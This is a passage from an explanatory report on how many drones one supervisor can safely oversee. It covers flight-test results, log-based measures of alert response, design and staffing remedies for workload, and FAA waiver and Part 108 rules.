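The one-minute predictions were more accurate than assuming no change, but not by much. The four-minute result looks more impressive, but oddly, the network predicted slightly better four minutes ahead than two. Giolando and Adams attribute this to a strong regular pattern at four-minute intervals.

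That pattern probably came from the experiment's timetable. Each level of work lasted seven and a half minutes, so a level that had not changed for four minutes was bound to change within the next four. A network could learn this rule from four minutes of history but not from two. Real shifts have no such timetable, so the result may not apply to them.

A second weakness is that the network learned to reproduce values from IMPRINT, a task model, and nobody tested whether it could predict when participants would respond late or make a mistake. Sensors on a supervisor also cannot detect an aeroplane that is about to turn towards a drone. They might give useful warning of a steady build-up of radio calls, but not of a sudden emergency on a quiet shift.

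### One programme from model to flight test

The programme in Ljungren's report used a task model, then a simulator and then real flights. Anzen Unmanned, a safety engineering company, ran it for the FAA with Asylon, whose drones patrol sites such as warehouses. Asylon's supervisors look after the drones and watch live video for security problems. The drones handle many faults on their own. For example, they return to base after losing the link and descend when they detect an approaching aircraft's radio signal.

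The team first listed every task that one drone creates, how long each task takes and how often someone must do it. For example, a supervisor must spend two seconds of every ten checking a drone that is descending to avoid traffic. The team then combined the timelines for several drones, assuming that a supervisor does one task at a time and must restart any task that an alert interrupts. A supervisor could complete all the regular checks on time for at most six drones. Emergencies could quickly use up that time, since checking five descending drones would occupy the supervisor continuously.

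In May 2023, seven supervisors worked simulated shifts with up to six drones. The team ran 52 test cases with problems such as lost links, failed monitors, lightning and intruding aircraft, and saw no potential safety issues. No planned case had more than six drones, so the simulations supported the view that six was workable but could not show that it was the maximum.

Both supervisors in the June flight test had taken part in the simulator tests. They completed 17 scenarios from a control room in Pennsylvania, totalling 87 flights and 25 flight hours. Simulated drones made 40 of those flights, and at most three of the six drones in a scenario were real. Two real drones flew at a busy airport in Rome, New York, where passing traffic added unplanned events.

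| Event | Time allowed by the model | Number of events | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic alert to start of avoidance | 9 s | 10 | 3.9 s | 24.7 s |
| Low battery alert to return | 2 s | 2 | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Lost link to return | 7 s | 2 | 28.2 s | 49.4 s |
| Lost radar feed to return | 9 s | 1 | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |

The average response time of 3.9 seconds for traffic alerts includes automatic manoeuvres, so it is not a measure of human response time. The fastest response took 0.3 seconds. The slowest came when a third traffic alert sounded while the supervisor was already dealing with two. Without that response, the average would be about 1.6 seconds. Ljungren concludes that the third alert exceeded the supervisor's capacity. The same scenario produced the highest TLX score of the flight test, 87, so the workload ratings and response times agreed in this case.

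The lost-link times are less reliable because, without the link, the control station could not show when the drone turned back. The team had to work out the time from conversations between the supervisor and a pilot at the site. In the 49-second case, the recording did not make clear when the drone turned.

Ljungren reports that the drones stayed well clear of other aircraft by a significant margin, and considers three simultaneous traffic alerts extremely unlikely in normal use. Asylon's sites would be far apart and at least five miles from an airport. Treating three simultaneous alerts as extremely unlikely is reasonable for one supervisor, but less so for a large company. Suppose each of six drones gets a traffic alert once every ten flight hours, and each encounter lasts about 170 seconds, as the task model implies. If the alerts are independent, three will overlap about once every 7,600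 hours for one supervisor. With 100 supervisors on duty, one of them will face this about every 76 hours.

The alerts in the test also depended partly on the design. One of the first two sounded because someone had set a drone's alert threshold too cautiously. If a company used that setting across its whole fleet, overlapping alerts would become much more common.

The ratings also look better than they should because they cover the whole crew, including the safety pilots beside the real drones and a backup colleague in the control room who often had little to do. The median TLX score was 23, far below the figure for air traffic controllers. A low workload score from the backup colleague is not reassuring, because observers noticed that this colleague became complacent and reacted more slowly when something went wrong. When the supervisor had to leave without warning, the colleague needed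 about 30 seconds to take in the situation and contact the pilots at the sites.

### What logs can measure

Once a service is running, its logs can provide measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion of their workload:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per flight hour | Alerts divided by hours flown by all aircraft | It stays the same when each supervisor gets more aircraft |
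| Alerts per supervisor hour | Alerts divided by hours worked by all supervisors | It hides bursts |
| Share needing action | Alerts that needed a response divided by all alerts | Someone has to judge which ones did |
| Time to acknowledge | From the alert to the button press | It does not show understanding |
| Time to correct action | From the alert to the first command that would solve the problem | It leaves out alerts that never led to one |
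| Missed alerts | Alerts needing action that got no correct response in time, as a share of all alerts needing action | It leaves out dangers that triggered no alert |
| Interventions per flight hour | Supervisors' commands divided by hours flown | It falls when automation improves, but also when supervisors stop noticing problems |
| Peak simultaneous demands | The most unfinished tasks one supervisor had at any moment | It depends on when a task counts as finished |

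The first two measures are easy to confuse. If a company gave each supervisor five times as many drones, it could accurately report the same number of alerts per flight hour, even though each supervisor would hear five times as many alerts.

Peak demands reveal the bursts that hourly averages hide, such as the three overlapping traffic alerts in Anzen's flight test.

To count missed alerts, a company needs a record that does not depend on the supervisor's reaction. It could replay radar tracks or battery data after the shift to work out which alerts needed action, and by when. The replay could also reveal dangers that never triggered an alert. Anzen's observers noticed that supervisors occasionally missed a drone's change to return mode and failed to resume its flight. A log of only acknowledged alerts could easily omit such a lapse.

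### How acknowledgement times can improve while safety gets worse

Acknowledgement time is the easiest measure of response to collect, since the software records every button press, but it is also easy to shorten without making anyone safer. In Anzen's tests, alerts sounded during routine checks before and after flights, and supervisors could not silence traffic alerts. Ljungren reports that the constant sound distracted supervisors and made them less sensitive to real alerts. The team then added a requirement that supervisors be able to acknowledge and mute an alert.

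Muting removes a real nuisance, but it also gives supervisors a reason to press the button before they have looked at the map. In an invented company, the logs for the month before and the month after such a change might look like this:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 400 |
| Alerts that needed action within 25 seconds | 20 | 20 |
| Median time to acknowledge | 6 s | 2 s |
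| Median time to correct action, when there was one | 14 s | 13 s |
| Alerts that never got a correct action | 1 | 5 |
| Alerts that got a correct action within 25 seconds | 18 | 13 |

Supervisors acknowledge alerts three times as fast, and their measured time to correct action improves slightly, yet the share of alerts they deal with in time falls from 90% to 65%. If supervisors now miss some of the alerts they used to handle slowly, those alerts drop out of the calculation and the remaining responses look faster.

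The measure in the last row avoids both problems because it counts missed alerts and late responses as failures. Managers who set a target should use this measure, because a target for acknowledgement time encourages operators to press the button quickly, which is the habit that alert fatigue produces.

### What a small test can rule out

A test with no missed alerts does not prove that misses are rare. Suppose supervisors respond correctly in all 60 test events. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

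(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of events, which gives 3 / 60, or 5%. Ruling out lower rates takes far more events:

| To rule out a miss rate above | Events needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One miss in 60 would raise the upper limit to nearly 8%. Anzen had only ten timed traffic responses, and one exceeded the model's limit. Taken at face value, that result is compatible with a late-response rate as high as 39%. The 39% reflects the small sample and is not an estimate of how often Asylon's supervisors would be late, because some of the responses were automatic and the late one came in unusual circumstances.

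A 5% miss rate would matter in service. In the earlier example, a supervisor with ten drones meets a real danger about once every 100 hours. A supervisor who misses one in 20 would miss one about every 2,000 hours, and a company with 100 such supervisors on duty would miss one about every 20 hours.

The calculation also assumes that every event is a separate test. If six supervisors each face ten events, the company has 60 responses, but from only six people. If one in ten of its supervisors often responds late, a random group of six has a 53% chance of including none of them, and a group of two, as in Anzen's flight test, has an 81% chance. Recruiting more people is therefore better than giving the same people more events. For the simulator stage, Ljungren recommends at least five supervisors who represent the normal range and are not much more capable than most.

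Of Anzen's two flight-test supervisors, the one with more video-game and military drone experience reported lower workload. Ljungren suggests that this experience may have helped. But the other supervisor had less practice, having spent the simulator tests in the backup role, and a comparison of two people cannot show which difference mattered.

Small samples limit field research just as much. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) studied certified pilots on medical drone flights in upstate New York. The researchers had too little data for the statistical tests they considered and found few differences in pilots' performance or awareness as the drones became more autonomous, but a study of that size could easily have missed an effect.

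### Tests and quiet shifts

People in a test know that something will go wrong. Anzen's supervisors had 15 timed contingencies in 25 flight hours, with observers beside them and cameras recording them from the front and back. They knew from the purpose of the exercise to stay alert. *Development of NASA-TLX* states that operators' behaviour reflects what they think others expect of them as well as the demands of the task.

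A supervisor on an ordinary shift may expect nothing to happen, because nothing has happened for weeks. Test results are therefore probably closer to supervisors' best performance than to their usual performance.

A company can get evidence closer to normal work by reviewing how supervisors handled real alerts on routine shifts, including minor ones such as low batteries. One supervisor with ten drones would need about 6,000 hours to encounter 60 real dangers, but 100 such supervisors would encounter that many in 60 hours of operation. A large company can therefore learn more from a week of its logs than from most simulator studies.

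A drone company can also insert test alerts into normal shifts without warning. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The company would have to make sure that a test never delayed the response to a real problem or caused an aircraft to manoeuvre. If supervisors learned to recognise the test alerts, or assumed that any surprising alert was a test, the testing would increase the distrust it was meant to measure.

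### What companies publish

Companies name their measures more readily than they release results. Besides the measures from its trial with NASA, Wisk lists task models, heart rate variability, eye tracking and error rates, again without results. Wing is more open and took part in the Oregon State study, whose results are public. Anzen's public report includes workload scores and response times, but the company keeps its separate human-factors analysis proprietary.

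Drone companies readily announce how many deliveries they make and how many aircraft each supervisor oversees, but they rarely publish how many alerts each supervisor receives per hour, what share need action, or what share are missed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a high ratio of aircraft to supervisors works because supervisors respond well or because they have not yet needed to respond.

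Programmes also lack a common set of definitions. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026) describes two efforts in a NASA-sponsored working group that could help. One subgroup is developing measures of workload, system performance and safety. Another is working on simulations that companies could run thousands of times to see when people need to intervene and what happens if they don't. Those simulations will need realistic figures for late and missed responses, and the companies' own logs are the best source for them.

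## Design and staffing changes that reduce the load

A company whose logs show late or missed responses can change the alerts, the displays, how much of the work software does, or the number of people on shift. Most of these remedies shorten one part of the response but create a new way for it to fail. In most tests of these remedies, people supervise four to six simulated aircraft for half an hour or less at a time, so the evidence is better on how a remedy works than on how much it would help over a year of shifts.

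### Removing alerts that need no action

The most direct remedy for alert fatigue is to stop sounding alerts that supervisors can safely ignore. In the earlier example, a detector gave 200 false alerts and about one real alert per 1,000 flight hours. Suppose 150 of the false alerts come from a single wind turbine that the radar keeps reporting as an aeroplane. If an engineer blocks reports from that spot, 50 false alerts remain, and the share of alerts that are real rises from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 50.

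The block also suppresses alerts for real aircraft that fly past the turbine. The change is worthwhile only if having fewer false alerts leads supervisors to act on enough of the remaining real ones to make up for this loss. If 5% of real dangers arise near the turbine, a supervisor who used to act on 80% of real alerts would have to act on more than 84% of those that remain.

Engineers can add a timer so that an alert sounds only if a condition lasts. A drone's battery voltage may dip for two seconds when the motors work harder, and a five-second timer would ignore the dip. The timer would also delay every real alert by five seconds. That delay hardly matters for a battery with four minutes left, but it would use up almost half of the 12 seconds that a supervisor at UPS Flight Forward may have when a light aeroplane approaches.

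A timer that delays alerts can hide a real fault. A failing motor might cause one two-second dip after another, and the timer would restart each time, so the supervisor would hear nothing until the motor stopped. The staff at Nogales made a similar mistake by hand when they cleared one console lockup after another as routine. Software that suppresses alerts for brief dips should still count the dips and sound an alert if there are too many, for example five within a minute.

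### Grouping and ranking the rest

Grouping related alerts helps when many arrive at once. In the earlier example, a network failure cut off ten drones and the supervisor received 40 accurate messages. An alert about one drone's failing battery could be anywhere among them. If the software combines the 40 messages into one line and lists the battery alert separately, the supervisor has two items to read. At five seconds each, they reach the battery alert within ten seconds, instead of about 100 on average.

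A grouped alert can hide a drone with a different problem. If one drone's radio fails at the same moment as the network, its message is identical to those from the other nine. When the network comes back and only those nine reconnect, the software has to take the remaining drone out of the group and give it a new alert. If the grouped alert disappears once most drones have recovered, the supervisor may not realise that one is still missing.

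It is better to rank the remaining alerts by time left only among the aircraft that the operator can still help. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, show why always starting with the aircraft that has the least time left can fail. Suppose each task takes three seconds. If two drones have two and four seconds left, the operator cannot save the first, and trying to would lose both. If they have four and seven seconds left, starting with the more urgent one saves both.

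In the earlier airspace closure, six drones had 180 seconds before they reached the boundary, and each new route took 40 seconds. A good list would show at once that the supervisor had time to reroute only four by hand and had to command the other two to hover immediately. A real list would also have to account for consequences, since a late parcel matters less than a possible collision.

Lim and colleagues built this rule into a ground station and tested it with 30 volunteers at a university in Seoul. Each person handled six simulated drones for ten minutes with an ordinary station and ten minutes with the new one. When a drone entered a target zone, the participant looked for a target in a photograph and clicked a button before the drone left. Each session had 170 of these tasks. The new station highlighted the drone to deal with next, showed a countdown and changed the screen colours as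 time ran out.

| Measure | Ordinary station | New station |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
| Share of time spent blinking | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Share of time with eyes fixed on one point | 69.4% | 69.2% |

The improvement in the first three rows is statistically reliable but small, at about three more tasks out of 170. The blinking and fixation results could be due to chance. The smaller pupils may reflect less effort, or only the new station's different screen colours.

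The experiment does not show that the ranking caused the improvement, because the new station introduced all its features together. Participants rated the colour changes on the control screens as the most helpful feature and the recommended next drone as much less helpful. It is also unclear how much practice contributed. In the paper's description of the procedure, participants used the ordinary station first, but the results section refers to a random order. If everyone did use the ordinary station first, ten minutes of practice could easily account for a quarter of a second per task.

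### Sound and touch cues

A supervisor looking at one screen can miss a change on another but can still hear or feel a signal. Graham and Cummings (2007), in *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, tested sound cues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Forty-four military personnel supervised one or four simulated strike drones while listening for a code word in radio chatter. They had to correct drones that drifted off course or would reach a target late.

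One study compared continuous sounds with beeps as alerts for drone drift and late arrivals. For drift, participants heard either a continuous sound that changed gradually as the drone drifted or a single beep when it left its path. For late arrivals, they heard either a continuous chord or a beep. The continuous sound worked better than the beep for drift. But participants who heard the continuous drift sound together with a beep for late arrivals responded worst to late arrivals, probably because the continuous sound drowned out the beep.

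The beeps lasted only about 8 milliseconds for drift and 18 for late arrivals. Longer beeps might have done better in both comparisons, so the results are weak evidence for continuous sound. There is stronger reason in them to be cautious about adding one sound to another. An air-taxi supervisor already has to listen to controllers, and a constant tone could make an instruction or a warning harder to hear.

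Touch avoids that competition. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) tested a vibrating wristband that signalled drift and an inflatable vest that signalled late arrivals, again with four simulated drones. In one session, the wristband buzzed continuously, more insistently as a drone drifted, and the vest stayed inflated until the participant dealt with the late arrival. In the other, the wristband buzzed once when the drone was ten degrees off course, and the vest inflated for two seconds.

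Donmez and colleagues analysed results from 12 people. Participants corrected drift about 2.5 seconds faster with the continuous buzzing cue and responded to late arrivals about 1.7 seconds faster with the brief inflation cue. The researchers conclude that continuous cues suit gradual changes and brief cues suit single events.

The result for late arrivals is fragile because the researchers left out five responses of 34 to 42 seconds, four of them from the session with the brief cue. They attributed most of these to problems with the vest, which is a fair reason to exclude them. But if a typical response took five seconds, including all five would add about three seconds to the average for the brief cue and less than one to the average for the continuous cue, eliminating the brief cue's advantage. A supervisor who misses a two-second cue also gets no second chance to notice it, which would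 matter in a control room even if the equipment worked perfectly.

Most participants disliked the constant buzzing, and some thought it slowed them down, although they were faster with it. People who find a cue annoying may stop wearing the device. Several participants suggested a wristband that buzzes only when a drone has drifted too far, and buzzes harder as the drift grows, which seems a sensible compromise.

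Participants' workload ratings and the number of radio calls they answered did not differ reliably between continuous and brief touch cues. The study had no session without cues, so it cannot show how much touch helps overall. Some participants waited for a buzz before checking the screen, which saves attention while the device works but leaves them slow to notice a problem if the device fails.

### An assistant that recommends a command

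Sound and touch can help a supervisor notice an alert faster, but the supervisor still has to decide what to do. An alert that suggests a command can speed up that decision. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe a NASA simulation of this approach in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four small drones mapping a wildfire and the firebreaks bulldozers had cut.

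The assistant gave the mission a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the score changed. At a score of 50, the assistant recommended a command, such as sending a drone back to base, and selected it on the screen. The pilot could preview, change or send the command, or choose something else, and could type "why" to get an explanation.

Each pilot flew two 15-minute scenarios with the assistant and two without. In one, a drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the other, the weather worsened around all four drones.

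| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first command, battery | 77.5 s (2 pilots) | 43.0 s (5 pilots) |
| Average time to first command, weather | 66.8 s (5 pilots) | 33.5 s (10 pilots) |
| Workload rating | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Situation awareness rating | 27.4 | 27.3 |
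| Trust rating, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.55 |

The ratings of workload, awareness and trust showed no significant differences. This is not very surprising, because a pilot who has not noticed a failing battery has no reason to feel busy or unaware. The paper also reports no significant difference in performance, but the number of pilots who acted suggests a large one. In the battery scenario, eight pilots acted only with the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of a split this lopsided would be 1 in 128. For the weather, where five pilots acted only with the assistant, it would be 1 in 16.

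The simulation cannot show how much of the benefit came from the recommendation, because pilots without the assistant had to spot the battery problem themselves. A plain battery alert might have helped nearly as much, but there are too few response times to tell.

The researchers scripted the assistant's messages in advance, so each recommendation fitted the problem. In each scenario, only half the pilots previewed a command before sending it. If the assistant had recommended sending a drone home through closed airspace, some pilots might well have approved it. Several pilots wanted the assistant to show its reasons without being asked, which would make errors easier to catch but give the pilot more to read.

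An assistant also adds messages. The risk score changed several times in each 15-minute scenario. If each change sent a message, these messages alone would exceed the industrial target of one alarm every ten minutes over a normal shift. In routine service, it would probably be better to send a message only when the supervisor needs to act.

### How much authority to give the automation

NASA's assistant proposed a command and waited for approval. Designers can instead have the automation wait a set time and then act unless the supervisor vetoes the command, or have it act at once and report afterwards. The airspace closure shows how much time each arrangement saves. Suppose software can draft all six routes instantly, a supervisor needs 15 seconds to check each one, and the veto period lasts 20 seconds. Each drone must have its new route within 180 seconds.

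| Arrangement | Last route sent if the supervisor is free | Last route sent if the supervisor is busy for two minutes | Routes a free supervisor can check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor draws each route | 240 s, two late | 360 s, five late | All six |
| Software proposes | 90 s | 210 s, two late | All six |
| Software acts unless vetoed | 20 s | 20 s | One |
| Software acts and reports | At once | At once | None |

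Proposals work well for a supervisor who is free. For a busy one, they are six more requests waiting in the queue.

The veto here gives the supervisor time to check only one of the six routes, so they have less control than they appear to. Checking all six would require a veto period of 90 seconds. The closure allows that, because the drones would still have another 90 seconds before they reached the boundary. A traffic conflict with 12 seconds to spare does not allow enough time for a useful veto.

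When the supervisor is busy, the software sends commands unchecked whether it acts at once or first allows time for a veto. The company therefore has to show that those commands are safe without review. If it can, letting the software act at once is simpler and avoids the false reassurance of a veto that nobody has time to use. Otherwise, the supervisor needs more time to review commands or fewer aircraft to supervise.

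Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied automation that takes over tasks when a person's workload is high and returns them when it falls. They tested how people respond when the automation asks before taking over a task and when it does not. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, worked on four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a moving target and managing fuel. The software estimated workload from a task model rather than body sensors.

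In two of the four ten-minute sessions, a coloured switch suggested that the aviator hand over a task or take one back, and the aviator decided. In the other two, the software moved tasks back and forth without asking. One session of each type included a panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for a change. These are the average scores, with the awareness and radio scores out of 100:

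| Measure | Asks, no panel | Takes over, no panel | Asks, with panel | Takes over, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness: perception | 51 | 62 | 60 | 66 |
| Awareness: comprehension | 85 | 70 | 82 | 57 |
| Awareness: prediction | 36 | 21 | 54 | 72 |
| Radio task | 62 | 48 | 77 | 41 |
| Workload rating (TLX) | 61.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 62.2 |

When the software asked first, aviators understood the situation better and did much better on the radio task. They also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust, although the trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference. Workload ratings hardly changed, and aviators were slightly worse at reporting the current state of the displays.

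Some of the advantage in comprehension may come from the questions used to measure it. One asked which tasks the software had automated in the previous round, which a person who had pressed the switch would remember more easily. The radio scores do not have this weakness, so they are better evidence for asking first.

The report concludes that the information panel increased workload, harmed multitasking and weakened prediction, and it recommends hiding the panel in demanding operations. However, its own table of averages shows higher prediction scores with the panel. Multitasking efficiency was also higher with the panel, at about 0.80 compared with 0.63 without it, once the report's reversed scoring is undone. Unless the table contains an error, the study does not support hiding the panel.

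Vogl and colleagues recommend that automation ask before taking over a task in normal use and take over without asking only in emergencies. This approach is reasonable for drones as well, though the aviators they studied were doing cockpit tasks, not supervising a fleet. Software can ask before taking over routine weather checks because a slow answer does no harm, but it can't wait for permission to avoid a collision.

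Supervisors also get less practice as the automation gains authority. They practise finding a safe path when they draw routes by hand, and spotting a bad one when they approve proposals. A supervisor who only reads reports gets little practice at either, but may still have to draw a route when the software fails. If closures happen once a month, letting the software reroute aircraft and report afterwards removes 12 chances a year to practise under real conditions. The company can replace them with simulator sessions, which could also break up quiet shifts. Ten-minute experiments cannot measure how quickly these skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

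### Handing an aircraft to a colleague

When one aircraft needs sustained attention, a colleague can take over part of the fleet. The handoff itself takes time from both people. With invented but plausible timings, it might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The supervisor asks for help, and a colleague accepts | 5 s |
| Preparation | The colleague opens the aircraft's display and checks that the controls match its current settings | 10 s |
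| Briefing | The supervisor explains the fault, the aircraft's path, the time left, the commands already sent and who knows about the problem | 20 s |
| Readback | The colleague repeats the main points, and the supervisor corrects any mistakes | 10 s |
| Transfer | Control moves to the colleague, and both confirm who has it | 5 s |
| Recovery | The supervisor catches up with the remaining aircraft | 10 s |

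Handing off a fault takes the supervisor away from the rest of the fleet for a minute. This saves four minutes if the supervisor would otherwise spend five on the fault, but it is slower than fixing the fault directly if that would take only 40 seconds.

Skipping a step in a transfer of control can be worse than a delay. The Nogales crash followed a transfer in which the pilot skipped the preparation. If two supervisors skip the confirmation, each may believe the other is flying the aircraft. With an air taxi, the controller also needs to know whom to call.

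The engineers at NASA Langley propose handing off the troubled aircraft to a colleague, who can concentrate on it alone if they have no other aircraft or can pass theirs on. However, the operator who saw the fault develop then gives up the aircraft just when that knowledge is most useful, and the fault may get worse while they brief the colleague.

Alternatively, the supervisor can keep the troubled aircraft and hand off the healthy ones to a colleague. Healthy aircraft need only a short briefing and can fly themselves during it, so a misunderstanding is less dangerous. The supervisor can keep working on the fault except for the few seconds the transfer takes. But if both people began with ten drones, the colleague now has 19.

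One pilot may be able to supervise 19 delivery drones on a routine day, since the Wing pilots' workload hardly changed with much larger fleets. Nineteen air taxis would probably be too many, because each one adds its own radio calls. A pilot who is supervising three air taxis and takes over two more from a colleague could be overloaded as soon as they approach an airport.

How long a fault takes to handle also matters. A problem that needs a command within 30 seconds should stay with the person who understands it. A drone that has landed in a park may need half an hour of phone calls, so it makes more sense to hand it to a free colleague. A company could use both methods, but supervisors would need a simple rule for choosing between them, because deciding case by case takes time.

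### Sharing a fleet and keeping someone in reserve

Two supervisors can also share all their aircraft from the start, with whoever is free taking the next task. In the earlier queueing example, an aircraft waited two minutes on average for a supervisor who had five. Extending the same simple model to two people sharing ten aircraft gives these results:

| Arrangement | Time per task | Mean wait |
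|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors with five aircraft each | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Two supervisors sharing ten aircraft | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Sharing, with 30 seconds of coordination per task | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| Sharing, with 60 seconds of coordination per task | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 51 seconds |

Sharing cuts the wait to a third because an aircraft no longer waits for one busy person while the other sits idle. However, neither person follows every aircraft closely, so they may need time at the start of each task to catch up or check who is doing what. If this coordination takes about 38 seconds per task, it cancels the benefit. The backup colleague in Anzen's flight test needed about 30 seconds to take in the situation, not far below that limit.

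It is probably better for each supervisor to keep their own aircraft and ask for help only when busy, so that most tasks need no coordination.

A spare supervisor can provide that help with little extra staffing. If ten supervisors watch ten drones each and share one reserve, the overall ratio falls only from 1:10 to about 1:9. If each supervisor needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need the reserve at once for about eight minutes in an eight-hour shift. The reserve also has to stay alert, but Anzen's observers saw their backup colleague become complacent.

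Neither sharing nor a reserve helps much when one event, such as a storm across the whole region, means all ten supervisors need help at the same time. A central control room has an advantage here because a colleague who looks after another city may still be free.

A company could go further and spread each city's drones across several supervisors, so that after a local closure each supervisor has one drone to reroute, rather than one supervisor having six. But every supervisor would have to follow the weather and air traffic in several cities. The Wing pilots spent most of their attention on the airspace, so this could reduce the workload during occasional closures but increase it the rest of the time.

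### Which remedies help when demand peaks

The hardest moments come when several aircraft need help before the same deadline. Many remedies make an ordinary hour easier without doing much for those moments:

| Remedy | Effect on an ordinary hour | Effect when many aircraft need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| Removing false alerts | Fewer interruptions and more credible alerts | Little, because the alerts are real |
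| Grouping messages | Little | The supervisor finds the separate problem sooner |
| Ranking by time left | Little | The same work, but fewer aircraft miss their deadline |
| Sound and touch cues | Faster noticing | Little, because the delay is mostly waiting |
| Recommended commands | Shorter tasks | A shorter queue, if the supervisor checks quickly |
| Acting and reporting | Fewer tasks | Aircraft no longer wait for the supervisor |
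| Handing off an aircraft | Frees the supervisor from a long fault | Little, if deadlines are shorter than the handoff |
| A reserve supervisor | Covers breaks and single faults | Helps only if the same event has not occupied the reserve |
| Fewer aircraft per supervisor | Less work | A shorter queue |

Assigning fewer drones to each supervisor is the most direct remedy, and its effect is the easiest to predict. If the closure affected three drones instead of six, the supervisor could reroute them all by hand in 120 seconds, with a minute to spare. Companies have more reason to avoid this remedy than any other, because they save money by giving each person more aircraft.

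That incentive can make peak workload worse even when the average improves. Suppose a company removes most of its false alerts, finds that its supervisors have time to spare, and raises each fleet from ten drones to 15. Their ordinary hours may be no busier than before. But if an airspace closure affects the same share of the fleet, each supervisor has to reroute nine drones instead of six. If the supervisor does this by hand, the last drone would get its new route after six minutes, although it needed one within three.

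## What regulators require before one person supervises several aircraft

A company that wants to give each supervisor 15 drones instead of 10 usually needs a regulator's permission. Some regulators set a maximum number of aircraft per person. Others ask the company to show that its supervisors can cope with the workload, and often let the company choose how to show it.

### Waivers and exemptions in the United States

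The FAA's ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds, known as Part 107, let a person fly only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive that limit if the applicant describes the operation and explains why it would be safe. Drone light shows depend on these waivers because one person may launch hundreds of drones on programmed paths. Organisers keep the area below clear, so a fault the operator misses endangers few people.

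A Part 107 waiver cannot allow a company to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight, so the delivery companies Wing, Zipline and UPS Flight Forward hold certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines. Those rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so each company also applies for exemptions from the requirements that do not fit a drone.

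The FAA considers each company's aircraft, software and procedures separately. UPS Flight Forward planned to begin with one drone per supervisor, while a Flytrex supervisor may oversee ten. Neither figure is a general US limit.

This approach lets the FAA look at the whole job, but outsiders can see only part of the evidence. The Air Line Pilots Association objected to this when it complained that the public could not see UPS Flight Forward's radar results. Later applicants also cannot easily tell what earlier ones had to prove.

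### What Part 108 would change

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed general rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the rules would cover flights below 400 feet at up to 87 knots, but not passenger flights. Wisk's ratio of three air taxis per supervisor would therefore need approval by some other route.

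The proposal's job titles are confusing. A "flight coordinator" would watch the drones and send commands, while an "operations supervisor" would be a manager responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. According to Pilot Institute, a training company, the supervisor would be "the final authority" over all the operating company's drones and could qualify through training, experience or expertise. The FAA fact sheet on the proposal says neither role would require a pilot certificate.

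The agency reasons that the industry increasingly relies on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention" to keep flights safe (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). This describes a routine Wing delivery well, but it fits UPS Flight Forward's design less well because the supervisor there has to carry out the manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the change as a shift of responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. This makes sense for workload, because a coordinator with too many drones usually did not choose the number. However, the manager who approves the number works for the business that saves money by raising it.

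### How many drones a coordinator could have

Part 108 would not set a single ratio of drones to coordinators. According to Nilsson, a company must not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, judged by FAA-approved standards. FLYING reports that the FAA would individually evaluate proposals to fly several drones.

The mention of emergencies matters because a company that counted only routine work could cite the Wing study to argue for dozens of drones per person. During an airspace closure, the same coordinator might have time to reroute only four by hand. The number allowed would depend largely on which emergencies the approved standards include and whether they can happen together.

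The proposal's numerical limits apply to companies. A company could apply for a permit, which brings lighter oversight but limits where and how much it flies, or for a certificate, which allows larger and riskier operations. DroneLife reports that a permit holder could have up to 100 drones in the air at once for delivery, and up to 25 for surveying, civic work or agriculture, although Nilsson gives the limit for agriculture as ten.

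These caps do not control workload. A company with 100 delivery drones in the air would be within its permit's cap whether it had ten coordinators on duty or one, and only the requirement for safe management would prevent it from using just one.

Certificate holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. This process could require a company to review late responses before enlarging its fleets. Nilsson notes that a sole operator who performs every role would be exempt from several of the safety management requirements. The exemption would reduce paperwork for very small businesses, but a person working alone has no colleague to take over an aircraft in trouble.

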